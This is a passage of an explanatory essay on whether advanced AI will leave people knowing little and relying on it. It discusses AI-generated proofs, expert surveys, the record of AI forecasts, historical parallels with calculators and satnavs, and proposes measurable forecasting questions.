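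AI will probably improve at explaining, but perhaps not as fast as it improved at proving. Lean can check whether a proof is right, so developers can let an AI attempt millions of them. There is no equivalent test of whether an explanation has worked. Length is an unreliable substitute. Cutting a proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 takes better ideas, but a shorter proof isn't always clearer. For example, the algebra about odd numbers is shorter than the description of the dots but explains less.

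A better test would be whether readers can solve a new problem after reading the explanation. Running this test takes time and willing readers, though an AI might learn to predict the results.

Some physicists and mathematicians look forward to AI's explanations. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews, recorded before the Riemann proof, that asked people how they would feel about a correct proof that nobody could understand. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped that AI would surpass people at interpreting proofs as well as producing them. Language models had patiently explained things he didn't know, even in his own field, and he thought they could do the same for new mathematics.

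Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, said in the same interviews that people might fail to understand a proof for two different reasons. Someone may have explained it badly, or it may be so complicated that nobody could read it in a lifetime. A good enough AI teacher would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. The proof of the four colour theorem may be too complicated in this way. The Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, which suggests that bad explanation was at least part of the problem.

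If Brown and Tsimerman are both right, mathematicians would stop contributing to mathematics but could still understand more of it than anyone does today. Like chess players, they would depend on AI but know their subject well. This would happen only if they wanted to understand the mathematics and someone paid for the years it takes.

### Learning what a machine has discovered

In chess, researchers have already tried to teach people ideas that a machine had worked out for itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All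 four did better on new positions of the same kind than they had on the first set.

This is encouraging because it means a machine can find ideas that the best human players don't have but can learn. But there were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. A bigger limitation is that the researchers kept only ideas that another program could learn, which excluded whatever was hardest to teach. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not what share of them.

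The pupils were also among the best players in the world. A grandmaster can see the purpose of a surprising move because she already knows thousands of similar positions, while a beginner would learn very little from the same move. Likewise, Radziwiłł could reduce 49 pages to half a page because he had spent years in the subject, and his half page is probably useful only to other specialists. People can keep learning from machines only if some of them have already learned a great deal without a machine doing the work for them.

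Other sciences have a harder version of this difficulty. AI may produce results in a form that scientists can't read, judge or build on, which some writers call the legibility problem. A biologist can't check an unexplained prediction in Lean. She has to run an experiment, and a successful one shows that the prediction was right once, but not when it will fail.

Scientists have worked with unexplained results before. Kepler derived three laws of planetary motion from observations without knowing why they held, and Newton later explained all three with a single theory. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because Kepler's laws were short enough for Newton to think about, whereas an AI might predict a cell's behaviour very well using millions of numbers that don't reduce to a few short laws.

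Judging theories only by their predictions can also hide progress. Tao told Patel that when Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the solar system, his predictions were less accurate than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. His theory was simpler, though, and it led to Kepler's. A system that always kept the most accurate model would have rejected Copernicus's theory. To prefer it, people had to see that it made more sense, which they could not do by comparing predictions alone.

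### Who will do the understanding

Tao's plan needs people who know enough to digest proofs. But De Toffoli and Duede write that aspiring mathematicians are particularly worried that AI may make human mathematicians unnecessary. Like a medical student who expects AI to take over her specialty, they have less reason to spend years learning number theory, even if the field will need them later.

Digesting proofs could give these people work if universities and funders rewarded it. Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and organising what others have proved. McBurnett reports that Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT similarly want recognition for exposition and teaching, which have traditionally brought little credit. They imagine AI agents distilling a huge library of machine-found mathematics, which mathematicians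 would interpret.

It isn't clear how many people would be paid to interpret proofs. Hundreds of research papers used to justify hundreds of posts because each paper took a person months to produce. If an AI can draft 265 pages of explanation in two days, a department may need only a few people to direct it.

Mathematicians have learned to understand proofs largely by struggling to find their own, but AI can now do a student's exercises. Tao wants teachers to restrict AI quite tightly when training young mathematicians, since correct homework isn't the point. The fact that the students in China got higher homework marks but lower exam marks suggests that he is right to worry. Universities can supervise exams and thesis defences, and could also expect doctoral students to explain a machine's proof at a blackboard without notes. A student who managed that would have learned much of what students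 used to learn by proving theorems themselves, though perhaps not how to find a proof.

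## How to turn the question into forecasts that can be checked

A university deciding how to train mathematicians, or a hospital deciding how to train doctors, has to guess what people will know and do in twenty years. Many people have published guesses, but most are too vague to check later.

### What experts expect

Elon University in North Carolina runs a research centre that regularly asks technology experts about the future. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* reports what 301 of them said in early 2025 about twelve human traits. The question was how living with advanced AI would affect each trait by 2035, compared with life before it. Five of the traits bear on what people will know:

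| Trait | Expect mostly harm | Expect mostly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity and willingness to think deeply** | 50% | 21% |
| **Confidence in one's own abilities** | 48% | 16% |
| **Thinking about one's own thinking** | 36% | 27% |
| **Decision-making and problem-solving** | 30% | 40% |
| **Curiosity and capacity to learn** | 29% | 42% |

More experts than not expect people to think less deeply, and more than not expect them to solve problems better. Both could happen if people solve the problems with AI. But the question didn't specify whether people would be using AI, so if a doctor makes better decisions with it and worse ones without it, that could count as an improvement or a decline.

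The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, gave a reason to expect decline. Most people find mental effort unpleasant, and AI that reasons well lets them avoid it.

The centre put the same questions to 1,005 American adults in July 2025. Elon University's *Poll* reports that the public was considerably more pessimistic than the experts about curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Among the public, 25% expected the overall effect on being human to be mostly for the worse and 9% mostly for the better (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025). Among the experts, 23% expected it to be mostly for the worse, 16% mostly for the better, and half expected good and bad in fairly equal measure.

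A second survey of experts, from the winter of 2025–26, is closer to the question of dependence. In the results published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 82% thought AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and another 13% said ten to twenty. Asked how much of human activity AI would "influence, guide or control" by that time, 56% said most or nearly all of it. That wording combines very different things, such as a weather forecast influencing a farmer and an autopilot controlling a plane.

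Anderson and Rainie (2026) acknowledge their survey's limits in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. They invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 answered at least one question. The sample wasn't random, and people with strong worries or hopes about AI were probably more likely to reply. Many respondents are futurists, consultants and technologists, who may know a lot about AI without being good at predicting how other people will behave. The results are a useful record of what interested people think, but they don't provide a probability.

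### How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasters who did give numbers have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months, including those he had made on LEAP, a forecasting panel. He had been more bullish than most:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **When AI solves a maths problem of Millennium Prize standing** | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
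| **Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems** | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined** | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **Share of work tasks done with AI's help** | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
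| **Large effects on GDP and employment** | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, made worse forecasts than AI experts. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks it would have been better to read their "six months" as six to 18 months.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. But the forecast for a set of cybersecurity tasks was 20 points too low.

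The last two rows of Todd's table matter most here because they are about what people do with AI. Of everything in his scorecard, the share of work tasks comes closest to measuring reliance. Forecasters who badly underestimated what AI could do were much closer on how much people would use it, and were right about the economy. So someone forecasting human knowledge should expect capable AI sooner than most experts did, but needn't assume habits will change as fast.

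AI forecasters have improved further since mid-2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and raises the question of how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

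AI forecasters have two weaknesses that matter for this subject. First, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they were significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") in tests about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters on these. Second, both AI and human forecasters keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

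Policymakers most want to know about cause and effect, which is even harder to forecast. For example, will children know more maths in 2035 if their country restricts AI in schools? The answer could be yes merely because countries with strong schools are more likely to impose restrictions. To measure the effect of the restriction itself, a forecaster has to compare countries that are alike in everything else that affects maths knowledge.

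### How long teams could stay ahead

The serious forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

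By their definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. A company could pass this point and still do better by keeping both, just as chess players working with computers did better than computers alone for years after Deep Blue.

Counting from the forecast date, people would stop adding anything to AI research around 2028 if it followed Go, in which Gwern thinks human-AI teams were useful for a year at best. If it followed chess, where that took twenty years, they would stop around 2047. The early end of that range looks more likely if AI systems that do research speed up their own improvement, which chess engines couldn't do. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In that case, people in most office jobs would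 have little time to work in partnership with AI.

There are good reasons not to rely on these dates. The group's forecasts have moved a lot in a year:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.
- In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the date forward by about a year and a half.
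- In November 2026, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

Outsiders can't check the METR estimate properly either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the popular charts imply, and that the gap is growing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

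A few years' difference in when AI overtakes teachers matters little for a forecast of what people will know in 2055. A child who starts school in 2026 will be about 34 in 2055, and AI will probably overtake her teachers in most subjects well before she finishes school, whether in 2028 or 2034.

### Writing, calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

Another way to forecast is to look at what happened with earlier tools that people worried would leave them ignorant.

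In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in about 370 BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on it instead of their own memory. The king also warns that they will seem wise without being so. Nobody measured Athenian memories, but people in literate societies rarely learn long poems by heart, so the king was probably right about memory. Writing also let people build on what others had found out, so he was wrong about wisdom.

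Calculators are the best-studied case. Many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills. In fourth grade, at about age nine, however, sustained use seemed to hold average students back.

People feared that search engines would make them stop remembering things. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues found that people remembered less of the information they expected to have access to later, but were better at remembering where to find it. In 2018 other researchers repeated another of their experiments and did not get the same result.

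The evidence on satellite navigation is more worrying, but there is less of it. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used it more had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. Thirteen of them were tested again three years later, and the heavier users' spatial memory had declined more. Mark Schaefer, a marketing strategist who answered Elon's 2026 survey, doesn't mind such losses: "I am happy to not read maps anymore".

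The four tools sometimes weakened the particular skill they replaced, but none made people ignorant in general. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* cases. With no cases of general ignorance in four, the estimate is 1/6, or about 17%. It is rough because it rests on only four cases, and a different choice of tools could change it.

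AI may differ from tools like calculators and satnavs in more than power. Students with calculators still had to decide which sums to do, and people kept learning by spending the time they saved on harder problems that the calculator couldn't solve. AI can solve those problems too. It can also take over a person's arithmetic, writing and medical knowledge at once, whereas someone who lost her sense of direction by relying on a satnav kept her other abilities.

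The calculator studies also describe children whose schools kept teaching arithmetic. In *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, also in Elon's collection, the writer Maggie Jackson argues that people usually adopt a technology unthinkingly at first and become more careful later. She cites universities that are returning to oral and handwritten exams. If schools likewise keep teaching the skills that AI can perform, the calculator studies are a better guide to AI's effects than they seem.

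### What to measure

A forecast can be checked only if someone collects the figures that will settle it. When Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, it gave a 7% chance, partly because nobody routinely counts colds across the whole population. Nobody routinely measures most of what people want to know about dependence on AI, either.

Four measures would cover most of it. Two show whether people still improve on AI's answers, and two show what they know.

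The most direct test of whether people add anything is to measure the value of a minute of human time, as the Stanford group proposes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) already extrapolate something similar in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how many times faster engineers work with AI, subtract one, and calculate how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers work twice as fast today and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast in six months, five times in a year and nine times in 18 months.

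That figure measures how much AI helps people, but the question here is how much people still contribute. An engineer who works nine times as fast may be making every important decision or just approving whatever the AI writes. To find out which, a company would have to let the AI do some projects without an engineer and compare the results with those of projects that had one.

One measure of how much people defer to AI in practice is the share of important decisions they make on its advice without checking it. Hospitals and banks could calculate this from their records if they agreed on what counts as a check. It might mean that the person wrote down her own answer first, ran a test, or consulted a source that doesn't depend on the same AI. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Ultimate Team-Up*, the futurist John Smart recommends a "two-source rule" of asking two or more competing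 AIs, as well as trusted people, before any critical decision. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking a second chatbot should count as a weaker check than asking a second doctor.

The simplest way to measure what people know is to give similar groups the same test every few years, without AI. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills already does this for literacy and numeracy in dozens of countries. It doesn't cover medicine or law, so professional bodies would have to test samples of their own members.

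The share of major new results that specialists can explain measures expert knowledge, which a test of ordinary adults would not measure. A country's numeracy scores could stay steady even if no one there understood its medicines.

Benchmarks that test AI alone are a poor substitute for any of these. They also become too easy as AI improves. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in nine months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

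### Three questions with dates

Here is how three of the measures might look as forecasting questions:

1. **Will doctors with AI beat the same AI alone in most trials published in 2030?** Count every peer-reviewed trial that compares the two on the full records of at least 2,000 real patients, with an AI less than 18 months old when the trial began. The trial must score diagnoses by what later happened to the patients. Answer yes if the doctors with AI did better in more than half of the trials. Cancel the question if there are fewer than five.
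2. **Will young adults' numeracy fall by at least 10 points by the next round of the Survey of Adult Skills?** Compare the average for people aged 25 to 34 in the 2022–23 round with the next one, using only countries that took part in both. Cancel the question if the OECD hasn't published the results by 31 December 2036.
3. **Will specialists be able to explain most of the major theorems that AI proves in 2028?** In January 2029, draw 20 at random from those that settled a question at least ten years old. For each, choose three specialists by lot and give them a year. Each then gives an hour's talk at a blackboard, without AI, and takes questions from two colleagues. A theorem counts as explained if the colleagues pass two of the three talks. Answer yes on 31 December 2030 if more than ten pass.

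These forecasts are useful tests mainly because of their detailed rules. Scoring doctors by what happened to the patients gives them no credit for sharing an expert panel's mistakes. The limit on the AI's age prevents a trial from making people look useful only because the model was old. Drawing theorems at random stops the organisers from choosing easy ones.

No rule for settling the numeracy question can establish whether AI caused a fall in scores. Scores had already fallen or stood still in most countries by 2022–23, before chatbots could have had much effect, so a further fall would show that people know less, but not that AI was the reason.

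### Multiplying the steps

The full forecast, that people will know little and depend on an AI that knows nearly everything, requires several things to happen. A forecaster can estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiply. The probabilities below are made up to show the method, and so are the ranges, which stand for what sensible people might disagree about:

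| Step, if all the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Range | Final answer across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2040, AI answers nearly every question better than any person** | 80% | 60–95% | 7–12% |
| **By 2045, people in most fields no longer improve on its answers** | 85% | 65–95% | 8–11% |
| **By 2050, people take most important decisions on its advice without a check** | 60% | 40–85% | 7–14% |
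| **By 2055, adults aged 25 to 34 score one standard deviation lower on unaided tests than in 2025** | 35% | 10–75% | 3–21% |
| **By 2065, schools and professions haven't reversed the loss** | 70% | 40–90% | 6–13% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.70, or about 10%.

The answer depends most on the estimated loss of unaided knowledge, because that is where reasonable estimates differ most. If the loss were one standard deviation, a typical young adult would know about as much as someone at the 16th percentile today. The students in China who used AI lost perhaps 0.7 standard deviations within 30 months, which supports a high estimate, while the history of calculators supports a low one.

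The definition of "little" matters nearly as much as the evidence. If a fall of half a standard deviation counted as "little", the probability of that step might be 60% instead of 35%, and the final answer would rise from 10% to 17%.

Chains like this one can easily make a forecast look too unlikely. One mistake is to ignore the condition attached to a step. Someone asked out of the blue how likely a large loss of knowledge is might say 20%. But the number in the table is meant to be the chance of a loss if people already accept AI's advice without checking it, which should be higher. Using 20% would cut the answer to 6%.

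Another mistake is to leave out other ways people could come to depend on AI while knowing little. They could accept its answers unchecked even though they could still improve on them, as most people did with Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot. On the made-up numbers, there is a 32% chance that AI falls short at one of the first two steps. If people then had a 40% chance of deferring to it anyway, and the last two steps were as likely as before, this would add about 3 percentage points. It would also be a worse outcome, because people would be giving up knowledge that was still useful.

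### What would change people's minds

The tests of young adults are the most relevant evidence on whether people will stop learning. If the first generation to go through school with AI does as well without it as people did in 2025, the probability of a large loss might fall to 10% and the final answer to 3%. If scores drop sharply in countries where students use AI freely but hold steady where schools restrict it, the final answer could double.

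The case for a lasting division of labour between people and AI depends heavily on open-ended work. Researchers could ask planners with AI, and AI alone, to design bus networks for the same towns, and judge the plans that towns adopt by ridership five years later. If the planners added nothing through several generations of AI, the case would be much weaker. That finding would barely affect the forecast about ignorance, though, because raising the probability that people no longer improve on AI's answers from 85% to 95% moves the final forecast only from 10% to 11%.

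Forecasting tournaments, whose results are easy to score, offer an early test of the view that people working with AI outperform AI alone only briefly. AI first won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. If skilled people using AI still beat the same AI alone in 2031, their advantage will have lasted several years longer than it did in Go.

Those who favour deferring to AI accept that people may know less, so test scores wouldn't change their minds. But they should worry about evidence that unchecked decisions go wrong without anyone noticing. A hospital could plant errors in the AI's advice on simulated patients and count how many the staff caught. If the staff caught almost none, and auditors later found that real errors had also gone unnoticed for months, it would be hard to maintain that deference doesn't harm patients. If the AI's real errors were rare and quickly corrected by other means,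 the staff's failure to catch the planted ones would matter much less.
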